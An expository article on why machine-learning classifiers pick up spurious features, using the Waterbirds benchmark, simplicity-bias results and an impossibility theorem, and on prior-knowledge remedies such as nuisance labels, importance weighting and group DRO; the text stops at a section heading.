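# Using prior knowledge to control which spurious features a classifier ignores

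## What spurious features are and why classifiers learn them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, for instance photographs into "waterbird" and "landbird". Developers mostly build classifiers by machine learning. They collect examples, label each one with its correct category, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Developers don't specify what makes a bird a waterbird. The procedure uses only pixels and labels, so the classifier may learn to rely on any property of the pixels that helps predict the label.

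Some of the properties that classifiers learn to use are spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) collects cases from many fields, including pneumonia models that depended on hospital identifiers and a quality-control model for sheet metal that tracked production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. Such models do well on data like their training data but fail when the accidental cue is gone. A radiologist or an engineer could often have named the cue in advance, and many methods now build such knowledge into training.

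### The basic terms

A *feature* is any property of an input that varies between examples, such as the shape of a bird's bill or the colour of the scenery behind it. A *core feature* is one whose relation to the label stays the same in every setting where the classifier will be used. For a classifier that identifies waterbirds, bill shape is a core feature because a duck has the same bill on a lake and in a car park. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data through a relation that can change elsewhere. The background is a spurious feature because most photographs of ducks have water in them, but a duck in a car park is still a waterbird.

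A *nuisance variable*, written z, is a dataset's record of the value of a spurious feature for each example. Here z would be an extra column reading "water" or "land". A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, such as "answer waterbird whenever there is water in the picture". *Reliance* is how much a prediction changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. One could measure reliance on the background by pasting the same gull onto a forest and checking whether the prediction changes.

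Shortcuts cause errors under *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is used on. For example, distribution shift occurs when a developer trains a classifier on photographs from the coast and deploys it at an inland bird sanctuary.

The ordinary way to train is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

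$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is the input, y the label, f the classifier, and ℓ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not include the nuisance variable z. Under ERM, a shortcut is as good as any other rule that lowers the average loss by the same amount.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of examples the classifier gets wrong. A *group* is the set of examples that share one label and one value of z, such as waterbirds on land. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. A classifier that gets 99% on three groups and 40% on waterbirds on land has a worst-group accuracy of 40%, however rare such pictures are.

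### When the shortcut is the most accurate rule

Suppose a classifier is trained on 1,000 images, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and can use two cues, the background and the bird's visible shape. The background matches the label in 95% of images. The shape matches it in 90%, since a bird may face away from the camera or have its feet hidden in the grass. The cues are independent given the label, so a misleading shape is equally likely whether or not the background is misleading.

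| Group | Images | Accuracy of the background rule | Accuracy of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |

The best way to combine the cues is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities. With equally many birds of each kind, the background contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the shape contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Each value is positive if the cue points to "waterbird" and negative if it points to "landbird". The cues disagree in 140 of the 1,000 images, and in all of them the sum favors the background's label because 2.94 is greater than 2.20. That label is right in 95 of those images and wrong in 45.

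On these data, the most accurate rule that can use both the background and the bird's shape gives the same answers as a rule that uses only the background. The background rule is 95% accurate in training, compared with 90% for the shape rule. If the backgrounds are then reversed so that they match the label in only 5% of images, the background rule's accuracy falls to 5%, while the shape rule's stays at 90%.

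ERM does not favor the shape rule. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best predictor from both cues has an average training loss of 0.119, compared with 0.199 for the best from the background alone and 0.325 for the best from the shape alone. A million more images drawn the same way would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the 95% and the 90% more precise. Even when the optimization works perfectly, ERM learns a shortcut with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

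### The Waterbirds benchmark

The example is a simplified version of Waterbirds, a real dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The water scenes were oceans and lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so the rare groups would be large enough to measure.

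The training set has 4,795 images, with 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the other three groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Unlike the 1,000-image example, the real set has more than three landbirds for every waterbird.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on these data with ERM. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% (weighting the groups by their share of the training set), but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. A network of this size can memorize 56 images without learning anything about waterbirds that applies to new images.

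Those figures are from 2019. In a comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), a method that uses a group label for every training image reaches a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. Some of the benchmark's labels needed correcting, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version.

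In the 2019 experiments, when Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after a single pass through the data, average test accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. At that point, the network's answers were nearly those that the background alone would give. Part of the explanation may be that the 56 images in the smallest training group hardly affect the average loss. There is also evidence that networks trained by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in many small steps, learn some kinds of features sooner than others.

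### Training reaches simple features first

In the bird example, the classifier relied on the background because it was the better predictor. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows that a classifier can rely on a simple feature even when it is the worse predictor. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If positives and negatives alternate in seven bands, the boundary needs six pieces.

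They then gave networks one simple coordinate that allowed 95% accuracy and many seven-band coordinates that each allowed 100%. The networks learned the banded coordinates and reached 100% when the simple one was absent, but stopped at about 95% when it was present. Shuffling the simple coordinate across examples then dropped their accuracy to chance.

Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit, and changing the photograph did not affect their predictions, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digit.

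These datasets were built to make the effect visible, and later work found it less absolute. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features kept part of their predictive power when simple features predicted the label only for some subgroups. The early experiments also did not show, step by step, how one feature displaces another during training.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small network whose inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither number alone predicts the label better than chance, so the network has to combine them. This combination is the core feature, which the paper calls the signal. The third number is the spurious feature. It equals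 the label with probability 1 − λ, so a smaller λ means a stronger correlation. The remaining d − 3 numbers are noise.

The network has two layers, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both at once on fresh batches of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar split each neuron's input weights into a part that responds to the spurious feature, one that responds to the signal, and a remainder, and track how fast each grows.

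- **Alignment.** In a very short opening phase, the spurious part of every neuron takes the same sign as that neuron's output weight, so that each neuron pushes the answer towards the third number.
- **Rapid growth.** The spurious and signal parts both grow geometrically, but the fixed push that the signal gets at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's answer on typical inputs is simply the sign of the third number.
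- **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of training. Under the logistic loss, an example affects the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ, the margin, measures how confidently the network classifies that example correctly. As the spurious part grows, the examples that fit the correlation get large margins and almost stop contributing. The growth of the signal shrinks exponentially with them. The exceptions still pull hard, but there are too few of them to matter.

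The theorem covers a training run long enough, up to minor factors, for the network to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. At the end of the run, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on examples that fit the correlation and at most d^(−C) on the exceptions, for a large constant C. As d grows, these accuracies tend to 100% and 0%, so the network ends up following the spurious feature even though XOR would classify every example correctly.

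The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so exceptions must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. It doesn't cover a fixed share of exceptions, like the 5% in the bird example. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations with d = 100 and an idealized calculation for a single neuron. In the simulations with a large enough λ, some neurons learned the signal after about 500 steps while others kept the spurious feature, so the network learned XOR without losing the shortcut.

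The idealized calculation suggests why. Without any signal, the spurious part stops growing when its margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.05 this is 2.94, the log-odds of the background in the bird example. After that, the exceptions still have enough influence for the signal to grow, at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.28 for 5% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%, so in this range the signal takes longer to overtake the spurious part when exceptions are rarer. These results cover two-layer networks with binary inputs and a single spurious feature, and it is unknown how far they carry over to a ResNet-50.

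The amount of data matters as well as the share of exceptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. A rule p then has a total cost of

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. To take invented numbers, suppose the core rule needs 1,000 more bits than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits on every label. The shortcut is cheaper up to 5,000 examples and the core rule from there on.

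Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits with an added colour and a small watermark, where the label depended on whether the digit was above or below five. Across their configurations, the dataset size at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted size.

More data helps here only if the core feature predicts the label better than the spurious one. In the bird example it doesn't, so the classifier never switches to the core feature. More data can even hurt. When watermarks drawn from a large bank of patterns predicted the label better than the digit did, networks relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and shifted to the watermarks as the data grew. The theory compares rules that use entirely separate features, but real networks blend features. The theory also predicts abrupt switches, while Marty and colleagues saw gradual ones.

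### What counts as prior knowledge

However the shortcut arises, the person training the classifier usually has *prior knowledge*, which here means information about features that is missing from the labelled examples. In the bird example, they know that the background may change but the relation between shape and label will not. The 1,000 images show that the background matches the label 95% of the time, but provably no amount of such data could show whether this will continue.

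The knowledge can be about what the classifier is for, as well as about the world. Steinmann and colleagues point out that someone might want to sort the same pictures by habitat. The background would then be relevant and the bird spurious, even though the pictures and labels are the same.

A training procedure also brings assumptions that are not in the examples, such as a preference for simple features. But nobody chose these assumptions for classifying birds, and in the XOR model they favour the wrong feature. Prior knowledge has to come from someone who knows the task, in a form that training can use. Sagawa and colleagues supplied it by deciding to record the background, which let them define the four groups.

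## Why labelled examples alone cannot show which features to ignore

No amount of labelled data can determine which features to ignore, because two situations that call for opposite rules can produce exactly the same training data, even with only two features.

### Two worlds, one training set

In a modified version of the bird example, the background matches the label in 90% of images, the same share as the bird's shape. The shape (cue a) and the background (cue b) are independent given the label. In world 1, cue a matches the label 90% of the time wherever the classifier is used, while the share for cue b can change. In world 2, cue b is stable and the share for cue a can change.

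The developer then tests the classifier on images where the unstable cue's correlation with the label has reversed. In world 1's test set, a matches the label in 90% of images and b matches it in 10%. In world 2's test set, these percentages are swapped. The table gives the number of waterbirds and landbirds per 1,000 images.

| What the cues point to | Training (both worlds) | Test in world 1 | Test in world 2 |
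|---|---|---|---|
| Both waterbird | 405 and 5 | 45 and 45 | 45 and 45 |
| a waterbird, b landbird | 45 and 45 | 405 and 5 | 5 and 405 |
| a landbird, b waterbird | 45 and 45 | 5 and 405 | 405 and 5 |
| Both landbird | 5 and 405 | 45 and 45 | 45 and 45 |

A classifier can learn from the training data what to answer when the cues agree. When they disagree, the training images are split evenly between the two cues, so the classifier can't learn which one to trust. But the cues disagree in 820 of the 1,000 images in each test set, and for those images the correct answers are opposite in the two worlds.

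World 2's test set is world 1's test set with every label swapped. An answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so any rule's two accuracies sum to 100%. Following cue a gives 90% accuracy in world 1 and 10% in world 2, and following cue b gives the reverse. Answering "waterbird" whenever either cue points that way gives 50% in both. So no rule, even one that sometimes answers at random, can beat 50% in both worlds, although each world has a rule that is 90% accurate.

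Anyone who knows birds would pick world 1, but not because of the training column, which is the same for both worlds.

### The impossibility theorem

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, prove that every learning algorithm has this problem. They start by defining the settings in which a classifier might have to work. In a *nuisance-varying family*, each setting D has the distribution

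$$p_D(y, z, x^*, x) = p(y, x^*)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid z, x^*)$$

where x* stands for the core features. The first factor describes how the label goes with the core features, and the last describes how a bird and a background make up a photograph. Both are the same everywhere. Only the middle factor, how often each background occurs with each label, depends on D.

Puli and colleagues also assume that the input determines the core features, and that the core features and the nuisance variable together contain all the information in the input about the label. These conditions are favourable for a learner. No new species or cameras appear, and the proportion of waterbirds never changes.

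Even so, for any learning algorithm there is a nuisance-varying family with the following two properties:

- One predictor is 90% accurate in every setting in the family.
- Given labelled examples from one setting, the algorithm does no better than 50% in some other setting.

The 90% predictor is the best one for the nuisance-randomized distribution, which is the training distribution reweighted so that the label and the nuisance variable z are independent. The algorithm can't do this reweighting because it doesn't have access to z.

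The first of the proof's two steps is to construct two families for which no single rule beats chance in every setting of both. Each input consists of two cues, each +1 or −1. In family 1, the first cue is the core feature and matches the label 90% of the time, while the second is the nuisance and matches with a probability ρ that depends on the setting. Family 2 swaps the cues' roles.

With four possible inputs, there are only 16 possible rules, and Puli and colleagues check them all on family 1 at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. Following the first cue on all four inputs gives 90% accuracy in both settings. Changing that rule's output on a single input lowers accuracy to 45%, at ρ = 1 if the cues agree on that input and at ρ = 0 if they disagree. Even with more changes, none of the other 15 rules gets above 50% in both settings. But in family 2 the first cue is the nuisance, and a rule that follows it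 is always wrong at ρ = 0.

The second step is to show that the families overlap. At ρ = 0.9, both cues match the label 90% of the time and are independent given the label, so swapping their positions does not change the distribution, and both families contain it. An algorithm trained on data from this distribution will fail on some distribution in family 2 if it learns to follow the first cue, and on some distribution in family 1 if it learns any other rule.

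The proof holds however the algorithm works, so a larger network or a better optimizer can't prevent the failure. But it only shows that each algorithm fails on some family. An algorithm that happens to rely on the right cue for birds will still do well on birds.

### Unequal cues

The proof relies on the two cues being equally accurate, but the problem also arises when their accuracies differ. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one cue matches the label 75% of the time and the other 85%. The data come in equal parts from two *environments*, or data-collection settings, but nobody recorded which environment each example came from.

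Data pooled from two environments may not show which of two cues is stable. The first cue might match the label 75% of the time in both environments, while the second matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or the second might match 85% of the time in both, while the first matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Once pooled, the two cases give identical frequencies for every combination of cues and label. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever pooled data contain a spurious feature, a different process could have produced the same data with all or part of that feature among the stable ones.

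They also tested this on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the CMNIST dataset, the digit's shape is the core feature and colour is spurious. They built a counterpart, MCOLOR, with these roles swapped. In both test sets, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

They compared ERM with three methods designed to avoid spurious features. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a second network with more weight on the examples that a biased network gets wrong. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses a biased model to infer which environment each example came from. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. They gave IRM the true environments.

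| Method | Test accuracy, CMNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM shown only the core feature | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL did as well as IRM on CMNIST, but on MCOLOR it relied on shape again and did far worse than ERM. Its CMNIST result therefore doesn't show that it can find core features without help. Only IRM did well on both datasets, and it had information that the other methods lacked.

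Both datasets are artificial, but measurements on less artificial data support the same conclusion. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured the mutual information between features and labels, which is how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. In RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions, facial expressions and superficial visual features had comparable mutual information with the labels. Ranking features by how well they predict the label would therefore not have separated the core features from the spurious ones.

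### Kinds of knowledge that break the tie

In the two-cue case, knowing that b can change is enough to choose between the worlds. Practitioners can supply this kind of knowledge in several forms, each of which depends on an assumption that the training data cannot confirm.

The most direct form of prior knowledge is a *nuisance label*, which records the value of a spurious feature z for each training example. Someone must identify the right feature and be able to record it, and any other spurious feature stays unrecorded. Sometimes a program can compute the label. Natural language inference, for example, is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), and a useful nuisance variable there is the fraction of words the two sentences share.

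Data from several known environments can also identify the unstable cue. If a matches the label 90% of the time in two places while b matches 85% in one and 95% in the other, then b is the one that changes. Lin and colleagues turn this into a training objective:

$$R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k} \big[ R_k(\omega, \Phi) - R_k(\omega_k, \Phi) \big]$$

Φ extracts features from the input, ω is a classifier shared by all environments, and ω_k is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. R is the average loss over all the data, R_k is the loss in environment k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket is zero when the shared classifier is the best one for environment k. The penalty is positive if Φ extracts b, because the best classifier then differs between the two places, and zero if Φ extracts only a.

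This works only if the spurious relation differs between the recorded environments while the core relation stays the same. If every dataset came from the same stretch of coast, b would look as stable as a. When nobody has recorded the environments, Lin and colleagues infer them from auxiliary information such as time or location, choosing the split that makes the penalty largest. The auxiliary information has to vary with whatever changes the spurious relation.

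Someone who can't name the spurious feature may still know enough about the core feature to remove it. If the task is to classify birds, for example, they can scramble patches of each image so that the bird's shape disappears. A model trained on these corrupted images can predict the label only from the features that remain. This assumes that the corruption removes the core feature and leaves the spurious one intact.

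The remaining form is an assumption about what ERM learns first. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, observed that networks came to rely on a spurious feature only when it was easier to learn than the core feature, and mostly early in training. If that holds, an ERM model's early mistakes point to the examples in which the spurious feature is misleading. This approach is attractive because no one has to name the feature, but it still relies on an assumption about the task. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) also argues that a method given no information about the bias has to rely on an assumption about it.

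The evidence for this assumption is mixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training, but only for a simplified model of the data and an idealized model of training. The XOR analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar also supports the assumption, under its own restrictions. But *Echoes* (2023) found that the biased models in existing methods failed to identify the examples that went against the spurious correlation. An easy feature can also be the core one, as colour probably is in MCOLOR.

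Methods of this type may still need nuisance labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ERM model, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. Puli and colleagues point out that developers need group labels to decide how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to use.

More recent methods also need assumptions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for the spurious feature in how a model's weights change during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset. The method's mathematical guarantee is useless if its assumptions fail. The paper recommends that a domain expert inspect each candidate direction and decide whether to remove it.

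### The dispute over single words

All these methods assume that someone can say which features are spurious. This is easy for birds and backgrounds, but researchers have disagreed about which ones are spurious in text.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest position, arguing that in language tasks every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive review. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear after "not" or in a sarcastic sentence, so in their view the word alone should leave a positive and a negative label equally likely.

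Real datasets don't meet this standard, and Gardner and colleagues model why. Suppose people who write examples discard a proportion r of those in which a given word appears with an unexpected label. The probability of the expected label given the word then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.2, it is about 56%, and collecting more data the same way does not lower it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that removing such correlations does both too little and too much. They give a training set of four short reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still learn that "very good" is always positive and misread "not very good". Balancing word pairs as well would prevent this, but if developers balance every combination of words,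 a model can learn nothing from the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some of these correlations are useful defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model should be able to assume so when a text doesn't describe their reaction.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) shows why counting words can't resolve the dispute. He considers sentences such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious", written by reviewers who tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. If 90% of the pizza sentences are positive, "pizza" predicts sentiment as well as cue b predicts the bird. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change whether the sentence is positive.

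A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. If half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither "not" nor "delicious" alone predicts the label, though adding or removing "not" reverses the sentiment. Distinguishing "not" from a word like "pizza", which predicts the label without affecting it, requires knowledge of how words affect sentiment. This is why Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without domain knowledge.

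### "Titanic" and "not"

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use this kind of knowledge to separate two types of spurious feature. Their examples are "Titanic" and "not" as cues to the sentiment of a film review. For a feature with value x_i in an example with label y, they ask two questions about what would happen if the feature were different:

- **Probability of necessity (PN).** If the example has the feature and the label y, how likely is the label to change when something else replaces the feature?
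- **Probability of sufficiency (PS).** If the example has neither the feature nor the label y, how likely is adding the feature to produce y?

In symbols, with Y(·) for the label the example would have after the change and c for the rest of the text:

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, c,\, Y = y\big)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, c,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

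Averaging over contexts gives each feature a single probability of necessity (PN) and a single probability of sufficiency (PS). Both are close to zero for "Titanic", because replacing one film's title with another almost never changes what the reviewer thought. The word may still correlate with positive labels, for instance if the search engine used to collect the reviews favours positive reviews of famous films. "Not" has a high PN, since deleting it from "not good" reverses the meaning, but a low PS, since adding it to a review doesn't reliably make the review negative.

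Joshi and colleagues count both "Titanic" and "not" as spurious because neither word is sufficient to determine the label. But a classifier should ignore "Titanic" completely, whereas it has to use "not" together with the words around it, because the combination is the core feature. The meaning of "not good" stays the same across datasets, even though the correlation between "not" and the label can change.

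Their experiments show that the two types respond differently to the same treatment. They used MNLI, a natural language inference dataset whose labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. They added "!!" to some hypotheses as an irrelevant feature, and used word overlap between the premise and hypothesis as a necessary one. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained the language model RoBERTa-large on one group, and tested it on the other.

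For "!!", models performed similarly on both groups. For word overlap, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially those labelled entailment, even though overlap no longer predicted the label in training. This is probably because the two groups require different skills. Classifying a high-overlap pair may only require recognizing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while a low-overlap pair may require background knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. Removing overlap from the model's internal representation also reduced accuracy sharply, while removing "!!" did not.

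Necessary features are also harder to test. A tester can check for reliance on "Titanic" by swapping the title and seeing whether the prediction changes. Removing "not" should change the prediction, so the tester has to keep the word and change the text around it, which introduces other difficulties. For example, RoBERTa-large was 93.6% accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, and 56.2% accurate on such pairs from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also require the model to understand constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as some passive sentences, so the lower score doesn't measure reliance on overlap alone.

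### Who decides what is spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. Machine learning researchers seldom use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. They sorted the reasons papers gave for objecting to a correlation into four "pragmatic frames", and some papers used more than one.

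| Frame | Papers | A model should use only correlations that | What someone still has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 (44%) | hold on unseen data | which data |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | are relevant to the task | what the task is |
| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | do no social or ethical harm | which harms count |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | a person would use | how people do the task |

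The frames often agree that a feature is spurious. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia classifier that used a metal token technicians place on patients before an X-ray. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its position varies between hospitals, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

In other cases, the definitions conflict. High tides and bright nights occur together because the moon affects both, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and a model could use it to predict tides. Online comments that mention minority groups are often abusive, and Bell and Wang treat this as a stable fact too. However, a toxicity filter that relies on it will also flag harmless comments by or about members of those groups. Testing on new data of the same kind might not reveal a problem, so the objection to this feature has to come from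 a judgment about harm.

The generalizability frame comes closest to defining a spurious feature as one whose relation to the label can change. But Bell and Wang note that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, and that researchers rarely specify which datasets they have in mind. Anyone who defines a nuisance-varying family has to be explicit, because writing the formula means assigning each feature to either x* or z.

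Which features to ignore depends on the task, as with sorting the bird pictures by habitat. Bell and Wang describe a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, in which a person poses with a tench, a kind of fish. "Tench" is one of the dataset's 1,000 labels, but "angler" and "person" are not. The person is a spurious feature for a classifier that names the fish, but a core feature for one that finds pictures of people fishing. Similarly, in Eisenstein's example, "the pizza" is spurious for deciding whether a review is positive but core for deciding what the review is about. A developer training both classifiers on the same sentences would put the dish in z for sentiment and in x* for topic.

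## Labelling the spurious feature and reweighting the training data

The most direct way to specify which feature is spurious is to label every training example with that feature's value, z. A developer can then weight the examples so that z no longer predicts the label.

### Weights that break the correlation

Any training distribution factors as

$$p(y, z, x) = p(z)\; p(y \mid z)\; p(x \mid y, z)$$

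In the bird example, p(z) is how common each background is, p(y | z) is how often each kind of bird appears on it, and p(x | y, z) describes what photographs of that bird on that background look like. The spurious correlation is all in p(y | z). Replacing this factor with p(y), the overall share of each label, gives the nuisance-randomized distribution:

$$p_{\perp}(y, z, x) = p(z)\; p(y)\; p(x \mid y, z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}\; p(y, z, x)$$

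The right-hand side is the training distribution times a weight, so the developer can train on the existing images and multiply each image's loss by the weight w = p(y)/p(y | z). Statisticians call this *importance weighting*.

Half of the 1,000 birds are waterbirds, but waterbirds make up 95% of the birds on water and 5% of those on land. A waterbird on water therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.05 = 10.

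| Group | Images | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 0.53 | 250 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 0.53 | 250 |

In the weighted data, the background matches the label half the time, so its log-odds are zero, while the shape's log-odds stay at 2.20. The best predictor is now the shape rule, which is 90% accurate in every group.

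The groups get equal total weight only because both labels and both backgrounds are equally common in this example. On the real Waterbirds training set, the formula gives weights of 14.7 for waterbirds on land, 5.2 for landbirds on water, 0.78 for landbirds on land and 0.27 for waterbirds on water. The 56 waterbirds on land then get 17% of the total weight instead of 1%, while landbirds on land still get 57%.

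### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make the data less informative. A standard measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give equally precise averages:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the bird example, this is 1,000²/5,263, or about 190. If exceptions made up 1% of the images instead of 5%, it would be about 40.

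Half of the total weight is now on 50 images. Of the 25 waterbirds on land, two or three would normally have a misleading shape. If five do by chance, the shape looks only 80% accurate in a group that counts for a quarter of the training loss. Adding more matching images, such as ducks on lakes, can never raise the effective sample size to 200, but adding 50 more exceptions would raise it to about 360.

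If the data contain no waterbirds on land, p(y | z) is zero for that group and the weight is undefined. Reweighting cannot help in that case, so the developer has to collect or create such images.

Reweighting can also have little effect on large networks. If a network classifies every training image correctly with high confidence, its loss is near zero on all of them, and multiplying that loss by ten still leaves it near zero. One alternative is subsampling, which here means keeping 25 images from each group and discarding the other 900. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, cite work by Sagawa and colleagues suggesting that subsampling gives more robust models than reweighting. Puli and colleagues add that subsampling doesn't work when z has very many possible values.

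Such a z can still be useful. It might be all the pixels along the border of a photograph, which nobody has to label by hand, instead of a word like "water". Every border is different, so counting no longer gives p(y | z) and a second network has to estimate it. If that network memorizes the training set, it assigns every correct label a probability of 1, so all the weights within a class become equal and the correlation between y and z remains. Puli and colleagues avoid this with *cross-fitting*. They split the data into five parts and compute the weights for each part with a network trained on the other four.

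Overconfidence is also harmful. Suppose the weight network estimates the probability of a matching bird as 99% when the true figure is 95%. Matching birds then get a weight of 0.505 and the exceptions get a weight of 50, so the exceptions hold 84% of the total weight and the classifier learns that water indicates a landbird.

### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds in 2019, uses the same labels but doesn't fix the weights in advance. It looks for the parameters with the lowest loss on whichever group currently has the highest:

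$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here g is a group and n_g is its size. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups with high losses and then takes a training step on the weighted loss.

In the bird example, group DRO leads to the same rule as importance weighting. The best predictor from shape alone has a loss of 0.325 in every group. No predictor has a lower average over the four groups, so none can have a lower maximum. The two methods differ when one group is harder than the others. For example, if grass hides the feet of waterbirds on land, group DRO gives that group more than a quarter of the weight.

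Memorization is a problem here too. ERM already classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training, and when every group's training loss is near zero, so is the worst-group loss that group DRO minimizes. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong regularization, a penalty on large parameters that keeps the network from fitting the training images so closely. Group DRO also needs reasonably large groups. If z is an image border, nearly every group has one member, and Puli and colleagues note that group DRO then encourages memorization.

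Methods that use group labels are still a strong standard, and one of them achieved the 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the 2025 comparison. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) say such methods have had remarkable success, but object that the labels require expert knowledge and a lot of work, and can't represent subtle cues such as a few particular pixels.

### Retraining only the last layer

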